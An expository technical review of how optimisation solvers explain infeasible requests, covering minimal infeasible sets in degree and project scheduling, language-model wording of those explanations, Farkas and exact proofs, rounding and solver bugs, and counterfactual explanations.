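Lera-Leri and colleagues open the LLMxMIP paper with an example of a good answer. It explains that Computational Finance teaches nothing relevant to the student's job, while Cybersecurity teaches Vulnerability Research, which the job requires. The student couldn't identify the rival course or the skill from the objective bound, because it combines every skill into one number. LLMxMIP has English templates for eight kinds of degree rule, but the paper lists none for the bound.

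The bound is easier to understand when the objective is something people already use, such as a project's finish time. A student has no similar sense of what a skill gap of 12 means. In X-MILP's main example, a project with 30 activities finishes at time 43, and the manager asks why activity 24 does not finish before time 41. The bound requires the whole project to finish by time 43. If the conflict includes it, the manager learns that finishing activity 24 that early would delay the project.

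A bare number can also be a poor explanation. In Gurobi's *Defending Your Model*, an employee, Amy, asks why she has to work five days in a row. Gurobi answers that limiting her to four raises the cost of the roster from 480 to 487. Amy learns the size of the increase but not where it comes from or whose shifts would change. Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid such comparisons, citing social science research that favours causes over numbers. Their minimal sets identify causes, such as the single free slot, but not the size of the loss or what the request would displace.

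Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) tested how much people value that information in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*. Their method forces the request into the plan and solves again, adding a second term to the objective that counts changes from the original plan. In their example, Alice asks why her bed is not in a shared storage depot. The short answer is that including it would lose 2 points of value, and the full answer adds that her bed, worth 2, would replace Bob's, worth 4. Khan also lists displaced orders, but counting the changes makes the list here less arbitrary, although ties can remain.

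The researchers gave 207 computer science students solutions that were unfavourable to them, followed by one of three explanations. One was an apology stating that the algorithm had generated this solution. The table shows the students' average satisfaction with each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Problem | Apology | Loss only | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | 1.64 | 2.95 | 3.17 |
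| Dividing tasks | 1.97 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Wedding seating | 1.65 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Delivery routes | 2.16 | 2.87 | 3.63 |

Even stating only the loss was rated higher than the apology. Describing the changes was rated clearly higher still for seating and routes, but made little difference in the other two problems, which Zehtabi and colleagues consider simpler. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than understanding, and no student saw a minimal infeasible set. Still, they suggest that a student whose course lost out to others would want to know which course it would replace. The minimal set would also help her by identifying the free slot as the obstacle, because she might be able to take an extra course over the summer.

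### Programming Fundamentals in semester 4

The LLMxMIP paper works through one question from start to finish. A future software engineer has Programming Fundamentals in semester 2 of her plan and asks why it is not in semester 4. Semesters 1, 3 and 5 are in autumn, and 2, 4 and 6 are in spring. The solver returns the request constraint and eight constraints from the degree model. The last column of the table refers to the graph described below.

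| | Constraint | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| r | Programming Fundamentals is in semester 4 | c1 |
| c1 | Programming Fundamentals appears at most once | r, c5, c6 |
| c2 | Programming Techniques is not available in autumn | c5, c7 |
| c3 | Object-Oriented Programming is not available in autumn | c6, c7 |
| c4 | Operating Systems Programming is not available in spring | c7, c8 |
| c5 | Fundamentals comes before Techniques | c1, c2, c6, c7 |
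| c6 | Fundamentals comes before Object-Oriented | c1, c3, c5, c7 |
| c7 | Techniques or Object-Oriented comes before Operating Systems | c2, c3, c4, c5, c6, c8 |
| c8 | Operating Systems is compulsory | c4, c7 |

If Fundamentals is taken in semester 4, Techniques and Object-Oriented can't be taken before semester 5. That semester is in autumn, when neither is offered, so they move to semester 6. Operating Systems requires one of them first, so it would need a seventh semester, and the degree has only six. The infeasible set doesn't include the objective bound, so the request is infeasible whatever score the student would accept.

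However, two of the eight reasons, c2 and c3, are unnecessary because the conflict remains without them. If the university taught Techniques in autumn, the student could take it in semester 5, but Operating Systems would still have to wait until semester 6, which is in spring, when that course is not available.

The solver kept c2 and c3 because it works with inequalities rather than whole rules. The rule that Fundamentals comes before Techniques consists of one inequality per semester, and the solver's set includes only those for taking Techniques in semesters 2 and 4. Only the ban on autumn then prevents the student from taking Techniques in semester 3, before Fundamentals, so the set must include it. Every inequality in the set may therefore be necessary even though some of the rules that the student reads are not. WhyUnsat avoids this by testing whole constraints.

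The printed inequalities also have a gap, because the prerequisite formula starts at semester 2 and so does not prevent the student from taking Operating Systems in semester 1, before any of the courses it depends on. As printed, the request and the eight constraints can therefore all be satisfied together. The software presumably rules this out, since the solver reported a conflict, and one extra inequality would fix the printed version.

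### The graph of reasons

A list of nine constraints does not show how they fit together. X-MILP therefore draws a graph with one node for each constraint in the set and a link between any two that share a decision variable. It then replaces the mathematics in each node with an English sentence, and the result is called the graph of reasons. In the example, r has a link only to c1, while c7, which concerns three courses, has six. (Applied strictly to the printed inequalities, the rule gives only ten of the 13 published links.)

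The graph of a minimal infeasible set is always connected, meaning a path of links joins any two constraints. To see why, suppose the graph had two separate parts.

1. Each part is smaller than the whole set, so its constraints have a solution, because the set is minimal.
2. The parts have no variables in common, since any shared variable would create a link.
3. Taking the values for each part's variables from that part's solution would therefore satisfy every constraint at once.
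4. This is impossible, because the set is infeasible.

A student can therefore trace a path from her request to any reason in the set. If the graph were in separate pieces, the set would not be minimal, but a set can have a connected graph and still not be minimal, as c2 and c3 show.

In a degree plan, the objective bound involves every course that teaches a relevant skill, so it probably has links to most of the other constraints, and the reader learns little from them. In a project, the finishing time depends directly only on the last activity, so the bound has links only to constraints on that activity, and the graph can show how the request affects the finishing date.

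The links also have no direction, so the reader still has to work out where the argument starts. *Stepwise Explanations of Unsatisfiable Constraint Programs*, by Bleukx, Gamba and colleagues, gives an example with five whole numbers between 0 and 20, i, j, k, l and m, and six constraints: k is at least 7, m is at most 10, i = j, l = 3i, k = i + j, and m is the largest of the other four. The minimal infeasible set contains all six constraints, so extracting it doesn't simplify the problem. A sequence of steps is much easier to follow. Since m is at most 10, so is l, which means i is at most 3. Then j must be at least 4 for k to reach 7, which contradicts i = j.

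Finding such a sequence takes many more calls to the solver than finding one minimal set. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) proposes saving time by starting from the proof the solver has already recorded.

### Reasons that go missing in the wording

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested whether the graph helps a language model write better explanations. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which led a popular ranking of language models in March 2025. For each of 65 questions about degree plans and 65 about projects, GPT-4o wrote one explanation from a plain list of the reasons in the minimal set and another from the same reasons with their links. The researchers then counted how many of the reasons appeared in each explanation.

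| | Degree plans, list | Degree plans, graph | Projects, list | Projects, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons included | 64% | 84% | 69% | 85% |
| Average number of words | 62 | 82 | 85 | 107 |
| Years of education needed | 20.9 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

GPT-4o had the minimal set in both cases, so the test compares two ways of presenting a solver's answer, not explanations with and without a solver. With fewer than five reasons, the plain list was enough to produce a complete text. The graph helped most with sets of five to ten reasons. It may not explain all of the improvement, because the graph prompt also put the reasons in a different order, with related ones closer together. The graph prompt also produced longer texts, and asking for more detail might have had a similar effect.

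The last row of the table is an estimate based on word and sentence length. A score of nearly 21 years means the explanations of degree plans suit a reader with a doctorate better than a student choosing first-year courses.

Leaving out even one reason from a minimal set can break the explanation, because the remaining reasons can always be satisfied together. For the question about semester 4, the text GPT-4o wrote from the list included only three of the eight reasons: that Fundamentals appears once, that it comes before Techniques, and that it comes before Object-Oriented. Its conclusion was that a later start would keep the student from taking those courses on time. But she could reply that Techniques in semester 6 would still be in time for graduation, and nothing in the text would prove her wrong. The real obstacle was Operating Systems, which the solver had found but GPT-4o left out.

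Some omissions are harmless, since few students need to be told that they take each course only once. Bleukx and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which constraints are simple enough to hide, but GPT-4o's omissions followed no such rule.

The count also does not test whether the text states each reason correctly. The text written from the graph included all eight reasons, but it gave both Techniques and Object-Oriented as prerequisites for Operating Systems, whereas c7 requires only one of them. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe this text as free of mistakes. A student who believed it might give up an elective to make room for Object-Oriented, which her plan does not include.

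Vasileiou and Yeoh compared explanations produced with and without a solver. Their system, TRACE-cs, uses a solver to extract a minimal set and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to put it into words. They tested it against GPT-4.1 alone, which received the schedule, the course descriptions, all the constraints and some sample answers. They judged the answers to 550 questions themselves, and found 100% of the system's explanations correct, against 54.1% of those from GPT-4.1 alone. GPT-4.1's accuracy on its own fell from 62% for questions about one course to 46.5% for questions about six. It also tended to list most of the constraints that applied, although the prompt asked for a minimal explanation.

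Vasileiou and Yeoh expect that newer models may narrow the gap. Their figure of 100% also does not rule out omissions, because a text can be correct in everything it includes and still leave out the reason that matters. Lera-Leri and colleagues found such omissions when they gave GPT-4o a plain list, as TRACE-cs does.

### A reason for a refusal that never happened

The answer to "Why is Programming Fundamentals not in semester 3?" differs from the answer about semester 4 because nothing prevents this placement. The student could take Fundamentals in semester 3, Techniques in semester 4 and Operating Systems in semester 5. The score would be the same, because it depends on which courses she takes, not when. The solver found no conflict, so LLMxMIP answers that her alternative is equally good.

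Lera-Leri and colleagues also put the question, which implies that there is a reason against semester 3, to a language model that had only the plan and the course data. The model answered that semester 3 would break the prerequisites of courses scheduled earlier in the plan. This is false, because the first course that depends on Fundamentals is in semester 4 in the student's table.

This is one example, and the paper's models date from early 2025. The 130-question test cannot show how common the mistake is, because the researchers left out every question for which the solver found no conflict.

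More recent studies have measured how often models accept a false assumption, though not in questions about schedules. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) phrased each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Models available in December 2025 were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate when they reasoned before answering, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims.

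Language models differ widely in how often they object to nonsense. Arena, which ranks these models, reports results on 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. GPT-4o clearly objected to 12% of them, OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 to 48%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 91%. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. Extra reasoning may be more useful for working out whether a course fits in semester 3, which is a different task from spotting nonsense.

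GPT-4o's mistake is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which neither study covers. A system with access to the constraint model does not need the language model to determine whether there is a refusal to explain, because it can find out with one feasibility check.

### How long the explanations take

Lera-Leri and colleagues generated 5,900 questions about degree plans. In most cases, the solver took about a hundredth of a second to find the plan and about as long again to extract a minimal set. They do not count the time taken to write the text, which they consider negligible beside their longest runs. For a degree plan, writing the text would take up most of the wait, since TRACE-cs took almost 15 seconds on average to answer a question.

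The slowest questions to answer were about why a course was not in the plan at all, and the researchers leave why they were slow to future work. These refusals may usually depend on the objective, so the solver would have to prove that no plan with the course scores as well.

Projects take much longer to schedule, but explanations take relatively little time to compute. For 1,440 projects with 30 to 90 activities, the median time was 31.2 seconds to find the schedule and 3.3 seconds to extract a minimal set. More than three-quarters of the explanations took less than a minute.

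The advantage disappears in some of the auctions that Lera-Leri and colleagues used as a second test of X-MILP. People bid on bundles of goods, and the optimiser accepts the bids that raise the most money without selling any item twice. Any single bid could win if the seller rejected all the others, so a losing bid is always outcompeted. Every explanation of a losing bid therefore has to include the objective bound. In one family of auctions with 100 or 200 bids, extracting a minimal set took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as choosing the winners.

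X-MILP is meant to avoid solving the problem again. For these auctions, though, solving again with the losing bid forced in would probably be quicker than using X-MILP. In Zehtabi and colleagues' four problems, the second solution rarely took more than ten times as long as the first, and for seating and routes it was notably faster. Solving again would also show the bidder which bids hers would displace and how much money the seller would lose.

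## Infeasible mixed-integer programs: the smallest set and the limits of solver arithmetic

The minimal infeasible sets that Lera-Leri and colleagues take from a commercial solver may not be the smallest. They may also be wrong, because solvers round numbers and contain bugs. A reader can check a claim of infeasibility with a little arithmetic for a linear program, in which every variable can take fractional values, but the check can take far more work for a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

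### A proof by addition

A carpenter has eight working hours. A chair takes one hour and a table takes two, and a customer wants at least four chairs and three tables. Let x be the number of chairs and y the number of tables. Each constraint appears below in "≤" form with a multiplier.

| Constraint | Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | x + 2y ≤ 8 | 1 |
| At least four chairs | −x ≤ −4 | 1 |
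| At least three tables | −y ≤ −3 | 2 |
| The van holds 20 pieces | x + y ≤ 20 | 0 |

Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results gives 0 ≤ 8 − 4 − 6, which is 0 ≤ −2. No values of x and y can make that true, so the constraints conflict.

These numbers are called Farkas multipliers, after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. The weights in the machine job were also Farkas multipliers, scaled so that the sum came to 0 ≤ −1. A system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some set of non-negative multipliers produces such a contradiction.

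The constraints with non-zero multipliers form an infeasible core, because the sum uses only them. Here, the core contains the constraints for the hours, the chairs and the tables, but not the one for the van. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) relies on the same fact, that at least one of the conditions behind such a proof must be false.

The core need not be minimal. Adding the two proofs for the machine job gives another valid proof, with non-zero multipliers on all four constraints. But some proof always has at most one more non-zero multiplier than there are variables, so an infeasible linear program with two variables always contains a conflict of at most three constraints, even if the model has thousands. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to compress its proofs.

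### Why whole numbers need longer proofs

Suppose three wedding guests have all fallen out with one another and there are only two tables. Let x, y and z equal 1 for a guest at the first table and 0 for a guest at the second. Seating every pair apart requires x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. This is impossible because two of the three guests must share a table. But x = y = z = ½ satisfies all three equations. Farkas multipliers therefore cannot exist, since they would prove that the equations have no solution even when fractions are allowed.

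The proof has to use the fact that a guest cannot be split, and a solver does this by considering cases. If x is at most 0, then y and z must each be at least 1, which contradicts y + z = 1. If x is at least 1, then y and z must each be at most 0, which also contradicts y + z = 1. Each case is a linear program with its own Farkas multipliers. The whole proof is a tree with three nodes, one for the original problem and one for each case.

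In larger models the cases split again, and the tree can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to the Fields Institute talk abstract *Can an infeasible MIP solve itself?*, mixed-integer programs lack a useful counterpart to duality, the theory behind Farkas multipliers. Finding a minimal infeasible set for them therefore usually means brute force, such as a deletion filter.

### A competition for the smallest set

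The yearly Land-Doig competition encourages new methods for solving mixed-integer programs. It is named after Ailsa Land and Alison Harcourt (née Doig), who invented branch and bound, the case-splitting method described above (Zuse Institute Berlin [ZIB], 2026). The 2027 task is to find the smallest infeasible set, and the competition provides 50 public models and an official checking program.

A set can include constraints, bounds on variables and whole-number requirements, and each counts as one element. Keeping a variable's whole-number requirement also keeps its bounds. In the seating problem, each variable has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, so there are 12 elements: three constraints, three whole-number requirements and six bounds. Since a whole-number requirement counts as one element but enforces both of its variable's bounds, Fischetti can leave out the six bounds and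 still find a smallest set.

The smallest infeasible set for the guests has four elements: the three constraints and the whole-number requirement for one guest, since the proof above needed only x to be whole. Fischetti's method uses the hitting-set relation to show that no smaller set exists. Any choice of values violates some elements, and every infeasible set must contain at least one of them, because otherwise those values would satisfy the whole set. Here, four choices of values are enough to prove that the set needs four elements.

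| x, y, z | Elements violated | Every infeasible set must contain |
|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½ | the three whole-number requirements | at least one of them |
| 1, 1, 0 | x + y = 1 | that constraint |
| 0, 1, 1 | y + z = 1 | that constraint |
| 1, 0, 1 | x + z = 1 | that constraint |

Every infeasible set therefore has at least four elements, so an infeasible set with exactly four is a smallest one. If the search stops before the lower bound equals the size of the best set found, that set is larger than the smallest by at most the difference between the two.

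Values that violate few elements are the most useful. Putting all three guests at the second table violates all three constraints, which shows only that any conflict must include at least one of them. Fischetti's program therefore adjusts each choice of values until it violates fewer elements. With this step, the bounds met in 16 of 50 Gurobi runs on ten of the competition's models, up from 5 without it.

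Finding a smallest infeasible set is NP-hard even for linear programs. A deletion filter can find a minimal one for a linear program in polynomial time, but for a mixed-integer program even a single feasibility check is NP-hard.

### How much shorter the smallest set is

Fischetti tested the method on the 30 public models with at most 1,000 elements, leaving out redundant bounds. Gurobi and the open-source solver SCIP each had five 20-minute runs per model. The lower and upper bounds met in at least one run on 17 models. The table compares some of the results with sets that came from Gurobi's own routine and then went through a deletion filter. All figures are medians of five runs.

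| Model | Smallest set | Gurobi's routine and filter |
|---|---|---|
| p0201inf | 9 | 9 |
| g503inf | 30 | 52 |
| neos-942886 | 33 | 72 |
| vertexcover | 197 to 200 | 200 |
| stein45inf | 22 to 211 | 211 |

The routine's set for vertexcover has at most three more elements than necessary, so further searching would gain little, but its set for stein45inf could be almost ten times as large as necessary.

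Lera-Leri and colleagues found much smaller differences when they tested X-MILP on projects and auctions. The commercial solver CPLEX returned a set of the smallest possible size in about 70% of cases, and one with more than two extra constraints in only 7%. Finding a smallest set took, on average, about 40,000 times as long as running CPLEX. They stopped every run after ten hours, so a ratio that high was possible only where CPLEX took less than a second.

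The results differ on the competition models. Fischetti's upper and lower bounds met on 16 of them, not counting one with a numerical problem described below. On eight of the 16, Gurobi's filtered set exceeded the smallest by more than two elements. These models are test problems rather than customers' questions, and their sets also count variable bounds and whole-number requirements. A planner with a different kind of model can't assume that either result applies.

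The extra elements also make the search harder. Fischetti tested an older algorithm, similar to the one Lera-Leri and colleagues used, on seven models. With Gurobi, the algorithm's lower and upper bounds met in all 35 runs when only constraints could be dropped, but in just 5 of 35 when variable bounds and whole-number requirements could be dropped too. With Fischetti's own method, they met in 34 and 18 runs, respectively.

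In return, the explanation shows which variables matter. For p0201inf, the smallest set has only two constraints if all variable bounds and whole-number requirements stay fixed, but the conflict then depends on 201 further elements that the reader has to take as given. If these can be dropped too, nine elements are enough in total. In five models, as in the seating problem, only one variable had to be a whole number for the conflict to occur.

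Fischetti developed the method on the competition's models, so these results may overstate how well it works. On 12 models from other sources, the bounds were equal for only two, and the sets were about as large as those from a deletion filter.

### When rounding changes the answer

Solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of binary digits, so even 0.9 is stored inexactly. To allow for rounding errors, solvers accept small violations of constraints. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) gives SCIP's rule for a constraint aᵀx ≤ b, which requires the violation divided by the largest of 1, |b| and |aᵀx| to be below a fixed tolerance. The competition's checker has a default tolerance of 0.00001.

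The model flugplinf, one of the 30, contains the constraint 0.9a + b − c = 0, where all three variables must be whole numbers, a and c lie between 57 and 75, and b lies between 0 and 18. This could describe a workforce in which 90% of 60 employees stay and three people join, which makes 57. But the closest number to 0.9 that the computer can store is 8106479329266893/2⁵³. The numerator is odd, so multiplying this fraction by a gives a whole number only if a is a multiple of 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. The constraint and the three whole-number requirements therefore form an infeasible set of four elements when the stored numbers are used.

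The workforce solution misses feasibility by only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the checker treats those four elements as feasible. When Fischetti allowed tiny violations, the bounds on the set's size met at 23 elements instead. A planner would want the longer explanation, because the shorter one only reflects how a computer stores 0.9.

In another model, bell3binf, rounding removes a real conflict. Fischetti's program found a set of 118 elements, and the checker accepted it as infeasible with both Gurobi and SCIP. A tree of three nodes proves that the set is infeasible with the decimals as written in the model file, such as 1.0585. But 42 of the coefficients change slightly when the computer stores them, and with the stored numbers the set has an exact solution.

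In a smaller example, the constraints x ≥ y + 1 and y ≥ x conflict. If the second becomes y ≥ 0.9999999999999999x, both hold at x = 10¹⁶ and y = 10¹⁶ − 1. This tiny change removes the conflict only because nothing limits the size of x and y. In bell3binf, 66 variables in the set have no finite bounds, and Fischetti's solution uses values as large as 1.1 × 10²⁴.

No planner would want such a solution, and the set does explain the conflict in the model as written. Still, the checker's verdict was false for the numbers it used. An explanation's soundness can depend on whether "the model" means the decimals in the file or their binary versions. *RPX* (2026), which certifies that one version of a model correctly replaces another, also warns that exact arithmetic and floating-point solvers can disagree near the tolerance.

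Some of the earlier tools largely avoid this problem. WhyUnsat's clauses have no coefficients to round, and CP-SAT, the solver Khan uses, accepts only integer coefficients. The risk is greater for models with decimal coefficients and unbounded continuous variables.

### One proof and a few solutions

When a solver reports that a set of constraints is feasible, it supplies a solution that anyone can check by substituting it into the constraints, but a report of infeasibility comes with no solution to check. *A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap in two-weight graph balancing* (2026), whose results depend on reports of infeasibility, describes settling the feasibility questions behind its main theorems again, this time without floating-point arithmetic.

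In a deletion filter, a false "infeasible" is the dangerous error, since it can leave a set that does not rule out the request.

However, the soundness of the final set depends on only one of the filter's checks. The filter returns the last set that the solver found infeasible. If that result is correct, every earlier "infeasible" result was correct too, because it concerned a larger set containing this one. Certifying a minimal set of k constraints therefore requires only a proof that the set is infeasible and k solutions, each violating a different constraint and satisfying the rest. The filter can use a fast solver throughout, and a slower, exact method can then check the final, much smaller set.

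Fischetti attempted exact proofs for one run on each of 16 models. In each run, the size of the set equalled a lower bound that also allowed for exact arithmetic. One proof had to show that the set was infeasible, and another that no smaller set could meet the conditions from the stored values. Both proofs used trees of cases with Farkas multipliers at the ends of the branches. A floating-point solver suggested the multipliers, and a separate program checked them with exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* recommends dividing the work this way because a badly rounded multiplier fails the check, so it cannot produce a false proof.

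Fischetti completed both proofs for 12 of the 16 models. For three others, one of the proofs reached its limit. The set for the remaining model, bell3binf, has an exact solution.

The length of an explanation is a poor predictor of the length of its proof. For five of the models, the proof of infeasibility had three nodes, as in the seating problem. For another, enlight4, the set had only 18 elements, but the proof was still unfinished after nearly 5.8 million nodes. A person could quickly read all 18 elements without understanding why they conflict.

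### Bugs that look like explanations

Bugs in the solver, like rounding, can produce false answers. Hoen and colleagues list false claims of infeasibility among the possible effects of bugs, and report that SCIP grew from about 704,000 lines of code to more than a million in ten years. Their tool, MIP-DD, takes a model that triggers a bug and simplifies it for as long as the bug still appears. It helped with 24 of the 51 documented fixes to SCIP's mixed-integer solving in versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1. Those bugs had various effects, so the figure does not measure how often SCIP wrongly reported infeasibility.

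One bug had been on the developers' list for more than three years. It was in a routine for presolving, the stage in which a solver simplifies a model before searching for a solution. The routine calculated a maximum as 153,600 instead of 313,600, and SCIP returned an incorrect solution. MIP-DD reduced the model to five variables and three constraints, small enough to check with a calculator.

As Hoen and colleagues point out, MIP-DD works much like a routine for finding minimal infeasible sets. If a bug makes a solver falsely report infeasibility, a deletion filter may therefore shrink the model to a small set of constraints that triggers the bug. The customer would then see these real constraints as the explanation, even though they do not conflict.

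Fischetti found a different kind of unsound set. When called through a Python interface with the removal of bounds switched on, SCIP's own routine returned, on three models, a set that had no linear constraints and was feasible. Checking the set with a solver was enough to catch the mistake.

### Exact solvers and the proofs they write

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs exactly. It uses fractions where it has to, and elsewhere uses faster floating-point arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. On a standard set of test problems with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 runs, compared with 342 for ordinary SCIP. The exact mode was about ten times slower, though the difference varied greatly between problems.

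In this mode, SCIP can also write a proof for another program to check. The proof format, VIPR, allows three kinds of step: adding multiples of constraints, rounding a limit when the other side must be a whole number, and splitting into cases. The guests' conflict needs only the first two. Adding the three equations and halving the result gives x + y + z = 1½. The total must be a whole number, so "at most 1½" becomes "at most 1", which contradicts "at least 1½".

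SCIP's proof starts from the model after presolving, so it would not expose an error like the one with 153,600. The proof could be correct even if presolving had simplified the model wrongly. Hojny and colleagues note that presolving can be certified separately, but only for models with yes-or-no variables and whole-number data.

Proofs can also be too large to check. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) splits a mathematical problem into 38 parts and reports that the official VIPR checker verified all 38 proofs in 1,970 seconds of processor time. A single run would have produced a proof of over a terabyte, more than the checker could handle. The 38 proofs do not cover the splitting, which needed a separate check.

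Checkers also have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives examples of false proofs that expose defects in checkers for logic problems. In one example, the formula requires "a or b" and "not a or b", which is satisfied when b is true. The supposed proof is a single line that declares a contradiction without giving reasons. To guard against such defects, researchers have built checkers that are mathematically proved correct, including one for VIPR.

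### What the word "certificate" covers

Anyone with the constraint model can check a minimal infeasible set, but how much the check proves depends on the method. A customer who accepts the set without checking it is trusting the solver's result, including any errors from rounding or bugs.

Running the check again with another solver can reveal doubtful cases, but it does not catch every error. Fischetti loosened 2,301 different sets by the checker's tolerance and retested them with Gurobi and SCIP. Both solvers found 1,979 of the sets infeasible. For 33 sets, at least one solver found a solution at the edge of the tolerance, and 289 were undecided because a run reached its time limit. Of the 1,979 sets, 117 came from bell3binf and have exact solutions, so both solvers were wrong about them.

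With a checked proof, the customer does not need to trust the solver but must still trust the checker and the model. A proof cannot show that somebody typed the right opening hours or labelled a constraint correctly, and *RPX* likewise leaves the translation from ordinary language into mathematics to a separate check.

Many explanations do not need a checked proof. Anyone can see that a three-hour job won't fit into an eight-hour day that already has six hours of bookings. Such a proof matters more for a set like enlight4's, where reading the 18 elements does not reveal the conflict.

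## A lecturer refused a Monday slot: what would have to change

A checked proof can show why a request is impossible, but the person who made the request usually wants to know what would get it accepted. *Counterfactual Explanation through Constraint Relaxation* (Gupta, O'Sullivan and Quesada, 2025) introduces the problem with a university timetable. A lecturer who normally teaches on Mondays asks why Course A is on Friday, a day the lecturer spends travelling. An administrator adds the constraint "Course A is on Monday", which may leave the model with no solution. The system reports that Course A can be on Monday if Course B moves from Monday to Tuesday.

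If the two courses share a hall, a minimal infeasible set might contain both Monday requirements and the rule that the hall holds one course at a time. This explains the refusal but leaves the administrator to work out a remedy. A correction set would identify a constraint to drop, such as the one that puts Course B on Monday, but not which day Course B should move to. The Cork answer, by contrast, includes the new day. It is a counterfactual explanation, meaning a small change to the facts that would have led to a different outcome. Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan had already objected in an earlier version of the work, *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022), that advice to drop constraints is not very informative.

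### Weakening a rule instead of dropping it

The Cork method separates background constraints, which must always hold, from users' requirements, which it can weaken. Each requirement has a set of weaker versions, the weakest of which imposes no restriction. Suppose the hall can hold one course a day. The requirement for Course B might weaken from "Monday" to "Monday or Tuesday" or to "Monday or Wednesday", and then to "any day".

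1. The algorithm adds the requirements to the background constraints one at a time, keeping each one that still leaves a feasible timetable. It keeps Course A on Monday and sets aside the requirement for Course B.
2. It replaces the requirement it set aside with the weakest version, so Course B can be on any day.
3. It then tightens that requirement in steps, with a feasibility check after each. "Monday or Tuesday" works if the hall is free on Tuesday. "Monday" does not, so the algorithm returns to the last version that worked.

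Course A has the hall on Monday, so Course B moves to Tuesday. If another course had already taken the hall on Tuesday, the algorithm would have moved Course B to Wednesday.

The first step depends on the order of the requirements. If Course B came first, the algorithm would keep it on Monday and weaken the lecturer's request, which wouldn't help the lecturer. The administrator can prevent this by making the request a background constraint. The algorithm also doesn't specify which requirement to tighten next, so two runs may give different answers. In every answer, no weakened requirement can be tightened further, but a different answer might disturb fewer courses.

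Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on project schedules rather than the timetable. Each requirement in these schedules relates the timing of two tasks, such as "task 3 and task 7 start and finish together". In their example with 16 requirements, the algorithm left five unchanged, weakened five and dropped six. The weakened requirement for tasks 3 and 7 lets task 3 finish first.

The main experiment used 465 projects in two versions and involved no users. In the first version, every requirement was that one task must end before another starts. The algorithm weakened a requirement in very few of these projects and mostly dropped requirements instead. The only way to weaken such a requirement without dropping it is to let the second task start the moment the first one ends, which gains a single unit of time. In the second version, the researchers chose the relations between tasks at random,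 and the algorithm weakened at least one requirement in every project. Real projects do not have random requirements, so this result does not show how often planners would benefit. Judging by the scales of the paper's charts, the runs took up to about 70 feasibility checks and 350 seconds.

*Human-Centred Feasibility Restoration* (Senthooran, Klapperstueck and colleagues, 2021) takes a related approach and tests it on two real applications. According to Gupta and colleagues, the method measures how far each constraint has to move, which places all the weaker versions on one scale. A single scale suits closing times better than days of the week, since "Monday or Tuesday" is neither weaker nor stricter than "Monday or Wednesday".

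### A possible timetable may not be the best one

The Cork algorithm stops once a feasible timetable exists, whatever its quality. An optimiser that also has an objective might still put Course A on Friday.

Suppose the hall is open for four hours on Monday and Course B has a firm booking for three of them. Course A needs two hours and Course C needs one. The timetable scores 3 points if Course A is on Monday and 4 if Course C is. A course that isn't on Monday moves to Friday and scores nothing. Only one hour is free on Monday, so Course C gets it. Course A would not fit on Monday even without Course C.

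If the lecturer persuaded the university to open the hall for a fifth hour, two hours would be free, enough for Course A or Course C but not both. The optimiser would choose Course C because it earns more, so the lecturer would still teach on Friday. Both courses would fit if the hall opened for six hours.

| Kind of answer | In the example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint to remove | the hall has no closing time | some timetable has Course A on Monday |
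| A change that makes the request possible | the hall opens for five hours | some timetable has Course A on Monday |
| A change that makes the request optimal | the hall opens for six hours | a best timetable has Course A on Monday |

Removing the closing time would also make Monday optimal here, but only because unlimited hours leave room for everybody. The university is unlikely to offer such hours.

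Opening the hall for five hours and raising Course A's value from 3 points to 4 would also make the request optimal. Whether this is a smaller change than opening it for a sixth hour depends on how many points an hour is worth, and somebody has to decide that before "the smallest change" is defined. This change also produces a tie with Course C, which the solver may break either way.

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization*, call a change a weak counterfactual if at least one best plan then includes the request, and a strong one if every best plan does. Five hours and an extra point is weak, while six hours is strong. A relative counterfactual only requires a plan of acceptable value that includes the request. If the university would accept 3 points instead of the present 4, the fifth hour is enough. For problems without whole-number variables,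 and under mild assumptions, a relative counterfactual takes about as long to compute as the original plan. Weak and strong counterfactuals are much harder to compute.

### Changing what the request is worth

Inverse optimisation starts with a plan and looks for the smallest change to the weights in the objective that would make that plan the best. In 2021, Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck adapted this idea in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, so that the user specifies only the request and the solver fills in the rest of the plan. They were motivated by the European Union's data-protection regulation, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though lawyers disagree about how far that right extends.

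Let c be the present weights and d the new ones. X is the set of all feasible plans, and R is the set of those that include the request. The task is to

minimise ‖d − c‖ subject to max { d·x : x in X } = max { d·x : x in R }.

The expression ‖d − c‖ measures the total change in the weights. The condition requires that, with the new weights, the best plan that includes the request is as good as the best plan overall. The constraints do not change.

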